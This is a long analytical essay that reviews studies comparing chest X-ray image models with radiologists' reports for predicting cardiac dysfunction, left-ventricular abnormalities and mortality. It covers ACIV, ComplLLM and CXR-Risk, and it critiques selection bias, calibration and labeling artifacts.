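At a threshold of 35%, the doctor scans the same 300 patients with or without the model, because its output never moves a patient from one side of the threshold to the other. At 70%, the doctor scans no one using the report alone, but scans 200 patients using the report and the model together. Another model could be more useful than this one at 35% and less useful at 70%, so a hospital would need to know its threshold before choosing between them.

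Statisticians call one signal Blackwell more informative than another if it is at least as good in every decision problem. The less informative signal is then equivalent to the more informative one with random noise added. The term is named after David Blackwell, who published the theory in 1951.

Testing every decision problem one at a time would be impossible, but with a yes-or-no state it is enough to test a simple family called V-shaped scoring rules. The umbrella problem belongs to this family. The best decision's expected payoff is 0 when *p* is 0 or 1, and it falls in a straight line from each end to its lowest value, −33, at one third. The graph is a V with its kink at the threshold for taking the umbrella. Every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no outcome, meaning one that rewards honest probabilities, is a weighted combination of V-shaped rules with different kinks, so a signal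 that beats another at every kink also beats it under every proper scoring rule.

Guo and colleagues moved the kink from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and compared how much each of the five models added to the report labels. At every kink, the Vision Transformer added the most and Inception v3 added the least. They conclude that the Vision Transformer is the most informative of the five for any decision about cardiac dysfunction.

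If the ranking is right, it is useful, because a hospital could choose among these five models before its doctors agree on when to act. Comparing accuracy isn't enough in general. Guo and colleagues also present the ranking as evidence of this, but it isn't, because the same models come first and last when ranked by AUC. A more convincing example would be two models with equal AUCs, one of which added much more to the reports.

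The ranking may also be fragile. Guo and colleagues call the differences in total information value slight, and they describe only one trained network of each type. Retraining the same architecture from a different random start usually changes its results a little, which might reorder the models in the middle and perhaps the leaders. The evidence therefore supports this particular Vision Transformer more than Vision Transformers in general.

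### How reliable are the estimates?

The whole approach depends on predictors that can extract the information in a signal. To check this, Guo and colleagues used three kinds of predictor to estimate the value of information from the chest X-ray compared with no information at all. One was a linear regression. Another used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. The last was a small neural network. The final column below subtracts the estimated value from the score, which should give the score of an ideal user with no information:

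| Predictor | Brier score | Calibration error | Estimated value | Implied no-information score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.834 | 0.039 | 0.086 | 0.748 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.841 | 0.026 | 0.108 | 0.733 |
| Neural network | 0.853 | 0.036 | 0.076 | 0.777 |

All three numbers in the last column should be the same, because the no-information score depends only on the share of patients who are ill. The score also can't be below 0.75, since predicting 50% for every patient guarantees that much. Two of the three values are below 0.75, and 0.733 is too low for rounding to explain. Perhaps the researchers calculated the scores and the values on different sets of images.

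If 0.777 is the correct starting point for all three predictors, the values become 0.057 for linear regression, 0.064 for gradient boosting and 0.076 for the neural network. The neural network then appears to find the most information instead of the least. The total value of the information in this task is therefore uncertain by almost a factor of two, and so is any conversion of the 20% into Brier score points.

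Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on the error of an ACIV estimate. For a payoff between 0 and 1, better use of the predictors' own outputs could raise the estimate by at most twice the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency among patients who received that prediction. For gradient boosting, the best-calibrated method, the limit is 2 × 0.026 = 0.052, about half of the estimated value of 0.108. For the neural network, the limit is 0.072, nearly as large as the estimate itself.

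The real error from poor calibration is probably much smaller than these limits. With the Brier score, the loss from miscalibration is the average squared gap. If every gap were 0.026, the loss would be only about 0.0007. However the gaps are distributed, the loss could not exceed 0.026.

The theorem doesn't limit two other, more worrying kinds of error. First, a predictor can be well calibrated and still miss most of the information. If it gave every patient the overall rate of illness, it would have no calibration error, but the estimated value of any signal would be zero. Second, the theorem limits only how far the estimate can be too low. ACIV is a difference between two scores, so it comes out too high if the predictor without the new signal is poor.

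When comparing models with reports, an estimate that is too high is the bigger concern. If the predictor given only the report labels makes poor use of them, the method will attribute information to the models that the labels already contain. This error may be small, because a few three-valued labels are fairly easy to learn from with thousands of patients. But the check with three predictors can't show that, because it measures the signal against a baseline of no information instead of against the reports.

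Overfitting could also inflate the 20%. Guo and colleagues used the test images to estimate how often each combination of label, output and illness occurs. If they scored the predictors on those same images, even a random signal would appear to add a little, because a predictor can fit coincidences in the data. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the AUCs of 0.76 to 0.80 show that the models detect something real.

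### Who gets the blood tests

The three sets together contain 30,572 images, about 8% of those in MIMIC-CXR. The study includes only patients whose doctors ordered a relevant blood test, and doctors order these tests mostly when they suspect a heart problem. The results therefore don't show how much a model would add for someone who had an X-ray for a cough and whose doctor never considered the heart, although a warning might be most valuable for such a patient.

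Selection can also distort the comparison among the patients who are included. A radiologist who reports fluid in the lungs gives the doctor a reason to order the tests. After a clear report, the doctor needs another reason, such as chest pain or breathlessness. The tested patients with clear reports are therefore sicker than other patients with clear reports, which makes the reports appear less informative than they are.

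The invented patients show how large this effect could be. Suppose doctors test all 300 patients with positive reports, of whom 200 are ill. They also test 200 of the 700 with negative reports, choosing those with worrying symptoms, and 80 of these are ill. Among all 1,000 patients, knowing the report lowers the Brier score by 0.0576. Among the 500 tested patients, it lowers the score by only 0.017, a 70% smaller improvement, although the radiologist's readings are the same.

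The model's measured contribution would also change, but the direction depends on which patients doctors choose to test. The model may keep most of its value if doctors choose patients by symptoms that don't show on the X-ray, but may lose much of it if they already notice the patients the model flags. Guo and colleagues don't discuss selection by testing, and the 20% could be too high or too low for chest X-ray patients as a whole.

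### A question the radiologists were not answering

Comparing the five networks' accuracy in predicting blood test results with the radiologists' would be unfair. The networks were trained on thousands of X-rays paired with those results, but radiologists don't write reports to predict them. When a doctor orders an X-ray to check the position of a feeding tube, the radiologist may write only one line saying where the tube is.

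ACIV avoids much of this unfairness. It doesn't require radiologists to name cardiac dysfunction, because the fitted predictor learns what each label implies about the blood tests. If 70% of patients with "edema: positive" have abnormal results, the predictor uses 70%. It therefore makes close to the best possible use of the labels for this outcome, much better than most doctors could manage in their heads. If the models still add information, it can't be because the radiologists didn't mention blood tests.

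However, the predictor can't recover observations that the radiologist never wrote down. A radiologist checking a feeding tube may notice a slightly enlarged heart but leave it out of the report as irrelevant. The experiment counts that as information the radiologist lacks. A doctor who has only the report lacks the information either way, but the result can't show that the networks detect signs radiologists can't see. Researchers could test that by asking radiologists directly for the probability that each patient's blood tests are abnormal. Advik Shreekumar's *X-raying experts* (2025), which Guo and colleagues cite, examines a similar task.

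Some of what the models add may also be information the doctor already has. Age and sex affect the risk of heart disease, and networks can infer much about both from a chest X-ray, as CheXzero did with sex. The report labels include neither, so a model could improve on the labels just by recognising elderly patients, but this would add nothing for a doctor who knows the patient's age. Adding age and sex to D before measuring the models' contribution would remove this problem, and MIMIC-IV contains both.

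The most serious weakness is that the labels are a poor substitute for the reports. Severe fluid in both lungs suggests heart failure much more strongly than a trace of fluid on one side, but the CheXpert labeler can give both the same positive label. An image model can distinguish them, and the method then counts that distinction as information added by the model, even though the radiologist also wrote it down.

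In the invented example, suppose the radiologist described the disease as "severe" in the 200 patients with positive reports and high outputs, and as "mild" in the 100 with positive reports and low outputs. The labeler would mark all 300 as positive, and the model would appear to add 0.0176. But someone who read the reports could already separate these two groups, so the model would add only 0.0069, by dividing the patients with negative reports. The other 61% of its apparent contribution would be an artifact of the labeler.

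Real radiologists' wording wouldn't match a model's output so neatly, so the loss in the actual study is probably a smaller share. But the error always goes in the same direction, because an ideal user of the full text can do everything an ideal user of the labels can, and usually more. The 20% therefore shows that the models add to the labels, but not how much they add to the reports themselves.

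If even these crude labels improve on every model, the full text of the reports should improve on the models at least as much. *COMPLLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) uses labels from the same two blood tests but starts from the report text, using a language model to extract the statements most likely to add to an image model's prediction.

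## Which statements in a report add to an image model's prediction

ComplLLM is a language model that takes a report and an image model's prediction and lists the statements in the report that should change the prediction. Guo and colleagues posted their paper on it in February 2026 and revised it in November. Their earlier measure, ACIV, gives a single number for everything a source adds to existing decisions. ComplLLM breaks the report's contribution into individual findings, which a doctor can look up in the text.

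### How ComplLLM learns what to pick out

The training starts with a list of candidate statements. A general-purpose language model extracts the heart-related findings that the radiologist explicitly called present, absent or uncertain, so "there is no pleural effusion" becomes "negative pleural effusion". Guo and colleagues discard candidates found in fewer than 20 reports. When they repeated this step twice, the three lists overlapped by 98% on average.

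The language model also marks which candidate statements each report contains. The researchers then fit a regression that predicts the outcome from these marks and the image model's prediction. They start with the image model's prediction alone, then add statements one at a time, each time choosing the one that improves the regression most, until no remaining statement helps enough. They then do the same for pairs of statements. An enlarged heart may be strongly linked to heart disease, but if the image model's prediction already reflects it, adding it won't improve the regression enough for it to be included.

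The statements that remain become the correct answers for fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a small language model from Alibaba. Each training example contains a report, the image model's prediction, the selected statements, and reasoning that another language model wrote to support them. The model writing the reasoning was told to assume that the prediction already reflects any heart-related finding not among the selected statements, and not to argue otherwise. Its reasoning therefore justifies a choice that the regression made, and isn't independent evidence that the choice makes medical sense.

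In the last stage, ComplLLM writes 12 lists for each report. Each list gets a reward based on how much it improves on the image model's prediction, and training makes lists with higher rewards more likely. On real data, this stage improved the results slightly and made them less variable.

### A test with a known answer

Nobody knows for certain which statements add to a real image model's prediction, so Guo and colleagues first built a case in which they did know. They ran the CheXpert labeler on the reports, dropped three vague labels, and fitted a regression that predicted cardiac dysfunction from the other 11. They treated the regression's yes-or-no output as the truth. The recommendation that ComplLLM had to improve on came from a model without access to two of the labels, edema and pleural effusion, so those two findings were exactly what it lacked.

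Edema and pleural effusion were also the two most important findings. In the full regression, the odds of cardiac dysfunction were 6.3 times as high when the report noted edema as when it didn't mention edema. For pleural effusion, they were 5.1 times as high.

ComplLLM recovered the hidden findings with an F1 of 0.67. The same language model without the training scored 0.42 with instructions alone and 0.38 with instructions and three worked examples. The untrained versions often named the right kinds of finding but attached them to the wrong reports, which is the mistake the training should correct.

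The scoring was lenient, though. A finding only related to edema or effusion counted as a match, and naming unrelated findings carried no penalty. ComplLLM's lists also included cardiomegaly, pneumonia and atelectasis, which the recommendation had already used. The test shows that the training works better than prompting, but that ComplLLM's lists contain mistakes even when the right answer is simple and comes entirely from the report.

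### Two percentage points on real X-rays

For the real test, Guo and colleagues used 12,146 X-rays and their reports from MIMIC-CXR. The outcome was again cardiac dysfunction as judged by troponin and NT-proBNP, and every patient had at least one of these tests later in the same hospital visit. The researchers took Google's CXR Foundation, an image model already trained on chest X-rays, and fine-tuned it on 8,502 of the images. It classified 81.9% of the other 3,644 correctly, and adding 12 statements from the reports raised this to 83.9%.

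If each X-ray is from a different patient, the image model was wrong about roughly 660 patients, and adding the statements reduced that to about 590. The net gain is about 70 patients, or one in nine of the model's mistakes. The statements probably also turned some correct predictions into wrong ones, in which case they corrected more than 70 mistakes.

| Statement in the report | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | Patients out of 3,644 |
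|---|---|---|
| No pneumothorax | 0.48 | 17 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.40 | 15 |
| No pleural effusion | 0.32 | 12 |
| Pulmonary congestion | 0.24 | 9 |
| Enlarged cardiac silhouette | 0.16 | 6 |
| Seven others combined | 0.34 | 12 |

Each gain measures what a statement adds beyond the image model and the other statements. The seven weaker statements concern heart size, congestion, edema and possible effusions. Three of them add only 0.02 points each, which corresponds to less than one patient.

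Plain prompting found statements that raised accuracy to 82.5%. HypotheSAE, an existing method for finding text features that predict an outcome, reached 83.1%. A benchmark model that wasn't limited to readable statements did about as well as ComplLLM, so the 12 statements probably captured most of what was easy to extract from these reports for this outcome.

The gain looks small partly because, as with the 1,000 invented patients, accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses 50%. Reports can also be informative even if they add little to the image model. The regression in the planted test used only report labels and was right in 81.8% of cases, almost the same as the image model. If those figures come from comparable patients, the report and the image predict the blood tests about equally well, and most of their information overlaps. But both figures would be unimpressive if about 80%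 of the patients had the same result, because guessing that result every time would do about as well.

Most of the useful statements describe things visible on an X-ray. The three about pleural effusion (present, absent and uncertain) together add 0.80 points, or 29 patients. An image model should be able to detect an effusion, so part of the gain probably reflects the limits of this model, which the researchers fine-tuned on a fairly small set of images. The report might add less to a better model's prediction. Some of the gain could also come from earlier X-rays that the radiologist had and the model didn't.

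Although ComplLLM starts from the full text, it produces statements much like the CheXpert labels. None of the 12 statements includes the size of an effusion or whether it has grown. The candidate list also covers only radiological findings, so it leaves out the patient's medical history, which often appears in the indication. The two points are therefore better read as the value of these 12 statements than of everything a radiologist writes.

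Rare findings are missing too. Guo and colleagues estimated that adding back the 30 candidates below their frequency threshold would change accuracy by 0.1 points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 0.6). This suggests that leaving them out has little effect on average accuracy, but a finding that appears in 15 of several thousand reports can hardly affect the average, even if it is decisive for those 15 patients.

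Because the outcome comes from blood tests, the study mostly avoids the leak described in *Prospective clinical indication, post-hoc report leakage, and fusion design* (2026), in which a model reads the text that its labels came from. But in the planted test, ComplLLM's lists included "positive troponins", so at least one report seems to have mentioned an earlier result of one of the tests that define the outcome. That statement isn't among the 12 in the real test.

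The study also can't show what the image model would add for a doctor who has already read the report, because it estimates only what the reports add to the model.

### Why "no pneumothorax" ranks highest

"No pneumothorax" adds more to the image model's prediction than any other statement, including those about effusions and heart size, even though the absence of a pneumothorax gives little information about the heart.

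"No pneumothorax" ranks above "pleural effusion" by only two or three patients out of 3,644, so a different sample could easily reverse their order. The ranking also favors "no pneumothorax" because it is a single statement, while the credit for effusions is split among three. Effusion comes first when the ranking is by finding instead of by statement.

"No pneumothorax" most plausibly helps the prediction because it suggests that someone had a reason to check for one, which gives information about the patient. *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined MIMIC-CXR reports that didn't find or suspect a pneumothorax. When the indication mentioned the condition, radiologists explicitly ruled it out in 42.7% of these reports, compared with 9.1% when it didn't. Doctors often ask about a pneumothorax after a chest injury, or after putting in a chest tube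 or a line into a large vein. Many of these patients are very ill, and severe illness can raise troponin and NT-proBNP even when the original problem wasn't the heart.

The regression from the planted test fits this interpretation. Compared with a report that didn't mention the finding, the odds of cardiac dysfunction were 1.35 times as high when the report said "no pneumothorax" and 2.2 times as high when it said "no edema". Nguyen and colleagues found that radiologists were about three times as likely to rule out edema when the indication mentioned it, and doctors who mention edema often suspect heart failure already. This could explain why "no edema" was associated with higher odds, even though fluid in the lungs is a classic sign of heart failure.

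This evidence is indirect because that regression didn't include the image model's prediction. The gains in the test that did include it measure only how much each statement helps, not whether it raises or lowers the predicted risk. "No pneumothorax" could instead identify some healthier patients, whose radiologists went through a checklist and found nothing wrong.

Reporting habits probably matter as well. In MIMIC-CXR, radiologists rule out pneumothorax more often than any other finding. Johnson and colleagues counted it as absent in 18.6% of examinations and present in 4.1%. They also note that the hospital's report templates changed over time and that radiologists could override them. In *Reporting Practice Matters*, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) describe how one radiologist may list every normal finding while another, who sees the same things, writes only "No acute cardiothoracic abnormality".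 They had a language model rewrite reports in a range of styles, including one that leaves out normal findings. Radiologists compared 480 rewritten reports with the originals and judged that in 98.8% of the pairs, the differences wouldn't affect the patient's care. Many radiologists would therefore feel free to omit ComplLLM's most valuable statement.

A radiologist's reporting habit could help predict a blood test result only if it were related to the kind of patient. For example, the radiologists who read most of the intensive care X-rays might use a template with a line for pneumothorax. The gain might then disappear at a hospital with different templates.

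"No pneumothorax" may also owe some of its predictive value to the statements that appear with it. Radiologists often rule out effusion and pneumothorax in one sentence, and the absence of an effusion is relevant to the heart. In *RadJEPA* (2026), a model that writes reports sometimes ruled out both conditions even when the radiologist had clearly reported one of them, which suggests how fixed this pairing is. A regression can't reliably separate the effects of two statements that appear together so often.

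Researchers could test these explanations by adding the indication, the patient's ward and the radiologist's identity to the regression. If "no pneumothorax" then no longer improved the prediction, its value would come from circumstances that the treating doctor usually already knows.

### Would the statements help a doctor?

Guo and colleagues interviewed two professors of medicine, a cardiologist and an internist, who looked at six cases between them. For each case, the physicians saw the X-ray, the report and the image model's prediction, and said whether they agreed with the prediction. They then saw ComplLLM's statements and an updated prediction, and said whether they trusted the new prediction more or less than the old one.

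Both physicians thought the statements mostly agreed with their medical knowledge, but they had some objections. In one case, the cardiologist noticed that ComplLLM had missed the patient's history of heart problems. In another, both called a statement only half relevant. It was named for the absence of an effusion but also covered the absence of a pneumothorax, and they said a pneumothorax was neither strongly associated with cardiac dysfunction nor the most likely alternative diagnosis. In a third, the internist accepted the statements but thought they might agree with the image model's prediction rather than add to it.

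The objection about pneumothorax is a problem for ComplLLM because the physicians discounted the finding that improved accuracy most. If the phrase works by identifying patients whose doctors were worried, the physicians were right that it has little to do with the heart, even though it helps predict the blood tests, as the regression showed. A doctor who sees it on a list of evidence about the heart could reasonably ignore it or trust the rest of the list less.

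Their approval of the other statements is weak evidence that those statements are complementary. Physicians can judge whether an effusion is relevant to heart failure, but they can't easily tell whether an image model's prediction already reflects it. Six cases are also far too few to measure whether the statements improve diagnosis. Still, both physicians were enthusiastic, saying that doctors already list evidence for and against a diagnosis and that ComplLLM could help with this. The cardiologist thought it could also support emergency doctors and general internists, who have less training in cardiology.

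The statements that ComplLLM picks out are already in the report, so in theory they add nothing for a doctor who has read the report and seen the prediction. But people and language models may not identify which statements matter most once they have the prediction. Guo and colleagues asked a language model to predict whether a conference had accepted a scientific paper. It was right 76.6% of the time with the paper and the human reviews, and 78.9% when it also had the statements that ComplLLM had picked out from those reviews.

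Their experiment with human decision-makers was about content moderation. They asked 232 people recruited online to judge whether the last reply in a conversation was toxic, and always showed them the verdict of one group of earlier raters. With no further help, participants were right 49.8% of the time. ComplLLM's statements, such as "promotes violence", raised this to 60.9%. The benchmark model's direct predictions contained more information than the statements, but participants who saw those predictions were right only 48.2% of the time.

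This is good evidence that readable reasons can help people more than a prediction alone, but it may not apply to doctors reading X-ray reports. Someone who sees "promotes violence" can check the conversation and immediately understand why it matters. A doctor who sees "no pneumothorax" can confirm that the radiologist wrote it, but can't tell why it should change the chance of heart disease.

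## Heart disease and death predicted from the image, compared with radiologists

When an image model adds information to a report, the radiologist may have misjudged the patient, or may have judged correctly but left information out of the report. Guo and colleagues' measure can't distinguish between these cases. Other researchers have compared models with radiologists using outcomes that don't depend on a radiologist's judgment, such as blood tests, ultrasound measurements of the heart, and death.

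### Radiologists who rank patients in the wrong order

In *X-Raying Experts*, the economist Advik Shreekumar (2024) looked for mistakes in how radiologists rank patients by heart health. Shreekumar used language-processing software to extract radiologists' claims about the heart from their reports, compared these claims with an algorithm's predictions, and used blood tests to decide between them.

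In a simplified version of the reasoning, suppose a radiologist flags a patient whenever the chance of heart disease, given everything on the image, is above some threshold. Then in any group that a model selects using the same image, every flagged patient's chance is above the threshold and every other patient's is below it. So if unflagged patients with high model scores are ill more often than flagged patients with low ones, the radiologist has put some patients in the wrong order.

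The radiologist in the example of 1,000 invented patients passes this test. Of the patients with positive reports and low model outputs, 40% are ill, compared with 30% of those with negative reports and high outputs. The radiologist could have judged every image perfectly and flagged everyone whose chance of illness was above 35%. The model would still add information, because a yes-or-no call doesn't show how likely illness is. If instead 50% of the patients with negative reports and high outputs were ill, no single threshold could explain the radiologist's calls. Misranking is therefore stronger evidence of a mistake than a positive ACIV.

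Shreekumar found that at least 55% of radiologists predictably misranked patients, though this figure doesn't measure how many reports were wrong. It is a minimum, probably because a better algorithm could detect more mistakes.

In the most recent version, from 2025, the figure is 58%. Shreekumar's doctoral thesis, *Healthy Behavior*, describes the method as a martingale test. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value is its current value, and rational beliefs behave this way. If you can tell that tomorrow's evidence will probably raise your estimate, you should raise it today. Similarly, if an algorithm can use an X-ray to predict which patients will turn out sicker than the radiologist indicated, the radiologist did not use all the information in the image.

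The patients came from Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital that also supplied MIMIC-CXR, so the result does not check Guo and colleagues' findings at a different hospital. But Shreekumar's design deals with a main problem in their study, that a worrying report can lead a doctor to order the blood test. Shreekumar used tests that were "exogenously administered", meaning that patients got them for reasons unrelated to the radiologist's conclusions. If that is right, the reports did not influence who was tested, although tested patients may still differ from other chest X-ray patients.

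The mistakes were mostly under-reactions, in which radiologists described patients as more alike than they were. For example, a radiologist might call two patients' hearts mildly abnormal when one patient is at much higher risk. This contradicts a leading hypothesis in the medical literature, that doctors err by giving too much weight to whatever stands out. In an earlier version of the study, Shreekumar (2024) reported that radiologists responded appropriately to a patient's age and symptoms but too little to the complex signals that the algorithm detected. The mistakes did not disproportionately affect underrepresented groups.

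Some of the apparent under-reaction could come from how it was measured. If software sometimes misreads a report, the extracted claims will track a patient's risk less closely than the radiologist's opinion does. Radiologists also have reasons to vary their threshold for mentioning a finding. They may report mild lung congestion in a breathless patient but leave it out for someone with a suspected broken rib. The ranking test would count this as a mistake if the second patient turned out to be sicker, even if the radiologist had noticed the congestion in both.

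### The human frontier and the machine frontier

Shreekumar divides radiologists' errors into the gap between individual radiologists and the best clinical practice (the "human frontier") and the gap between best practice and the algorithm's predictions (the "machine frontier"). In principle, reaching the human frontier would reduce radiologists' false negative rate by 20% and their false positive rate by 2%. Reaching the machine frontier would reduce false negatives by a further 12% and false positives by a further 2%.

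For the invented patients, if all these reductions are percentages of the radiologist's current errors, the improvement would look like this:

| | Ill patients missed | Well patients flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist now | 100 | 100 |
| At the human frontier | 80 | 98 |
| At the machine frontier | 68 | 96 |

Almost all the benefit comes from finding more ill patients, which fits with under-reaction.

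The human frontier can be higher than any individual radiologist's performance. A radiologist may recognise a faint sign of heart failure on one X-ray and overlook the same sign on another. Recognising it every time would improve the reports without any new medical knowledge. Models trained on CheXpert's report labels probably gain this kind of consistency, because they average out scattered mistakes in the labels.

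The estimates changed as Shreekumar revised the study:

| Version | Radiologists who misrank | Reaching the human frontier | Going on to the machine frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier abstract, 2024 | At least 46% | 6% more true positives, or 20% fewer false positives | 4% more true positives, or 14% fewer false positives |
| Later abstract, 2024 | At least 55% | 20% fewer false negatives and 2% fewer false positives | 12% fewer false negatives and 2% fewer false positives |
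| Thesis, 2025 | 58% | About two thirds of errors | About one third of errors |

The two 2024 versions agree more closely than they seem to. If radiologists catch 75 of every 100 ill patients, 6% more true positives means 4.5 more patients found, and 20% fewer false negatives means 5 more. For the machine frontier, both versions give 3 more. The share of radiologists who misrank changed more, from 46% to 58%, so it is better read as "about half or more" than as a precise figure.

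The split treats differences between reports on similar patients as inconsistency, so random errors in extracting the radiologists' claims would make the human gap look larger than it is. It also assumes that a single radiologist could reach best practice on every image, even when tired. The machine frontier depends on the algorithm, so a better network would increase the machine gap even if the radiologists didn't change.

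If the split is roughly right, a second radiologist, or a prompt to look at the heart again, could in theory recover about two thirds of what the algorithm adds. The thesis's only explanation for the remaining third is "the possibility that algorithms detect novel or complex signals".

### Hearts measured by ultrasound

Blood tests measure heart disease indirectly, while an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan, measures the heart itself. *Deep learning to detect left ventricular structural abnormalities in chest X-rays* (Bhave, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) used echocardiograms to train and test a model on 71,589 X-rays from 24,689 patients at Columbia University's medical centre in New York.

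The model was trained to detect two problems with the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. These were a severely thickened wall (more than 1.5 cm in men or 1.4 cm in women) and a dilated chamber (more than 5.9 cm across in men or 5.3 cm in women). Either can be present before a patient has symptoms of heart failure. Each patient had the echocardiogram within a year before or after the X-ray. The researchers kept all of a patient's X-rays in the same set, so recognising patients couldn't help the model.

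The model's AUC for detecting either problem was 0.80 on Columbia's test images and 0.76 on 8,003 X-rays from Stanford. Its AUC for thickened walls fell from 0.79 at Columbia to 0.67 at Stanford, while its AUC for dilated chambers fell only from 0.80 to 0.78.

Fifteen radiologists then read 408 of the X-rays, half from each hospital. In a third of them (136), the heart had at least one of the two problems. The radiologists' majority vote caught 66% of these and correctly cleared 73% of the others. With its cut-off set so that it also cleared 73%, the model caught 71%. It also did better than each of the 15 radiologists.

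The gap of five percentage points amounts to about seven of the 136 X-rays. If the model and the radiologists' vote disagreed on 30 of the 136, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that the model was at least as good as the radiologists than that it was better than their vote. When the model's cut-off was set to match the vote's 66% sensitivity instead, 63% of the patients it flagged had one of the problems, compared with 55% of those the vote flagged, which means about 20 fewer false alarms.

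In NewYork-Presbyterian's account of the study, senior author Pierre Elias says the model was roughly 7% more accurate than the radiologists. That figure seems to be the relative gain in sensitivity, from the radiologists' 66% to the model's 71%. Including patients without either problem, the model was right about 72% of the time and the radiologists' vote about 71%.

The gain would also be small in ordinary practice, where the problems are rarer than in the sample of 408. In Columbia's test set, 10.7% of X-rays came from patients with at least one of the problems. Among 1,000 X-rays with that rate, the model would identify about 76 of the 107 positive cases, and the vote of 15 radiologists would identify about 71. Each would also flag about 240 patients with neither problem, who might then have an unnecessary echocardiogram. But few hospitals have 15 radiologists vote on an X-ray, so the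 gain over a single radiologist could be larger.

*Diagnostic Tests for Stage B Heart Failure* (2026), a review of ways to find heart damage before symptoms appear, still cites a model with these results as its example of what AI can do with chest X-rays. It presents the model's advantage over radiologists as evidence that AI has a "complementary role", but greater accuracy doesn't establish that. Bhave and colleagues did not test whether combining the radiologists' calls with the model's output predicts the echocardiogram results better than either alone. If the model detected the same abnormal hearts as the radiologists plus seven more, it would replace their judgement of the heart instead of complementing it.

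### Age, sex and pacemakers

Bhave and colleagues gave the model each patient's age and sex along with the X-ray. This information, which a doctor already has, may explain some of the model's performance but can't explain most of it, because predicting the heart problems from age and sex alone gave an AUC of only 0.51 to 0.59. The model's copy of each X-ray was shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, while the radiologists received the X-rays in full resolution.

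Age and sex could still help more than those figures suggest. A chamber 5.6 cm across counts as dilated in a woman but not in a man, so knowing the patient's sex becomes useful once the model has estimated the heart's size. A fairer comparison would also give the radiologists this information, although they can often judge both age and sex roughly from the image.

Implanted devices are another possible shortcut, because a pacemaker is easy to see on an X-ray and suggests that the patient already has heart disease. When the researchers excluded patients with pacemakers, implanted defibrillators, or heart or lung transplants and retrained the model, its performance did not change significantly. They had already excluded portable X-rays because hospitals often use them for patients too ill to go to the X-ray department.

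These checks make it unlikely that devices explain the main result, but they don't cover everything. Maps of which parts of the image affected the model's output showed that the model was somewhat sensitive to pacemakers. The researchers couldn't identify patients with the breastbone wires that surgeons leave after open-heart surgery. They also found that a network could tell Columbia's X-rays from Stanford's almost perfectly, which could help a model if heart problems were more common at one hospital. This can't have helped in the comparison with radiologists, though, because exactly a third of the images from each hospital were positive.

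The model did equally well, with an AUC of 0.80, on X-rays taken before patients' first recorded echocardiogram at Columbia, when it might have given doctors new information. But all of these patients had an echocardiogram within a year, so they may differ from patients whose doctors never suspect heart disease.

### Deaths over 12 years

Studies that use X-rays to predict death test more directly whether image models add information, because some of them include what radiologists recorded. In *Deep Learning to Assess Long-term Mortality From Chest Radiographs*, Lu, Ivanov and colleagues (2019) trained a network called CXR-Risk to predict, from a single X-ray and no other data, whether a person would die within 12 years.

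The X-rays came from two American cancer-screening trials of people aged 55 to 74. Lu and colleagues trained the network on 41,856 participants in the first trial, PLCO, and tested it on another 10,464. They also tested it on 5,493 participants in the second trial, NLST, all current or former heavy smokers. They divided people into five groups by predicted risk. In PLCO, 53% of the highest-risk group died within 12 years, compared with 3.8% of the lowest-risk group.

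The researchers used hazard ratios to compare each group with the lowest-risk group. A hazard ratio of 2 means that people in a group die at twice the rate of people in the lowest-risk group. The researchers then adjusted these ratios for nine findings that radiologists had recorded, such as lung nodules, emphysema and an enlarged heart, and for ten risk factors, including age, sex, smoking, diabetes and previous heart attacks.

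| Predicted risk | PLCO, unadjusted | PLCO, adjusted | NLST, unadjusted | NLST, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Moderate | 3.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| High | 7.0 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Very high | 18.3 | 4.8 | 15.2 | 7.0 |

After adjustment for the recorded findings and risk factors, the very high-risk groups still had about five to seven times the death rate of the lowest-risk groups, so CXR-Risk added information that neither contained. In PLCO, the adjusted ratio was also 4.8 among people who had never had a heart attack, a stroke or cancer, so the score's association with death did not come only from the effects of those illnesses.

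The hazard ratios don't show how much of the fall is due to the radiologists' findings and how much to the risk factors, because Lu and colleagues adjusted for both together. The AUCs do separate them:

| Information available | PLCO | PLCO with CXR-Risk | NLST | NLST with CXR-Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' findings | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Risk factors | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
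| Findings and risk factors | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

CXR-Risk adds a lot to the radiologists' findings alone but much less once the risk factors are known, with the gain in PLCO falling from 0.16 to 0.02. Most of what the network adds therefore seems to be information a doctor could get by asking the patient's age and whether they smoke. Lu and colleagues saw signs of this when they mapped the image areas that influenced the network. These areas sometimes included the outline of the breasts, waist or chest wall, which gives clues to age, sex and build.

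A gain of 0.02 could still matter to some people, because the AUC averages over everyone and only 4.5% of PLCO participants were in the very high-risk group, where CXR-Risk made the most difference. But the risk factors were crude: smoking was recorded only as current, former or never, and weight only as obese, underweight or neither. Someone who smoked three packs a day for 40 years counts the same as someone who smoked lightly, but the network can distinguish between them if the damage is visible in their lungs.

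A later model, described in *Deep learning to estimate lung disease mortality from chest radiographs* (Weiss et al., 2023), predicted deaths from lung disease and expressed each person's risk as an age. In PLCO, people with a score above 75 years died of lung disease at 31 times the rate of people with a score below 65. The ratio fell to 12 after the researchers adjusted for how much people had smoked in their lives, their body mass index, their real age and several illnesses. Crude measurement of smoking and weight is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, at least for lung disease. However, this adjustment did not include radiologists' findings.

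In Lu and colleagues' study, adding the radiologists' findings to CXR-Risk changed its AUC from 0.75 to 0.74 in PLCO and from 0.68 to 0.70 in NLST. The findings therefore added nothing measurable in PLCO and a little in NLST. The drop of 0.01 in PLCO probably comes from how the researchers fitted or compared the models. The findings may have helped more in NLST partly because radiologists recorded emphysema or related lung disease in 14.8% of participants there, compared with 2.5% in PLCO.

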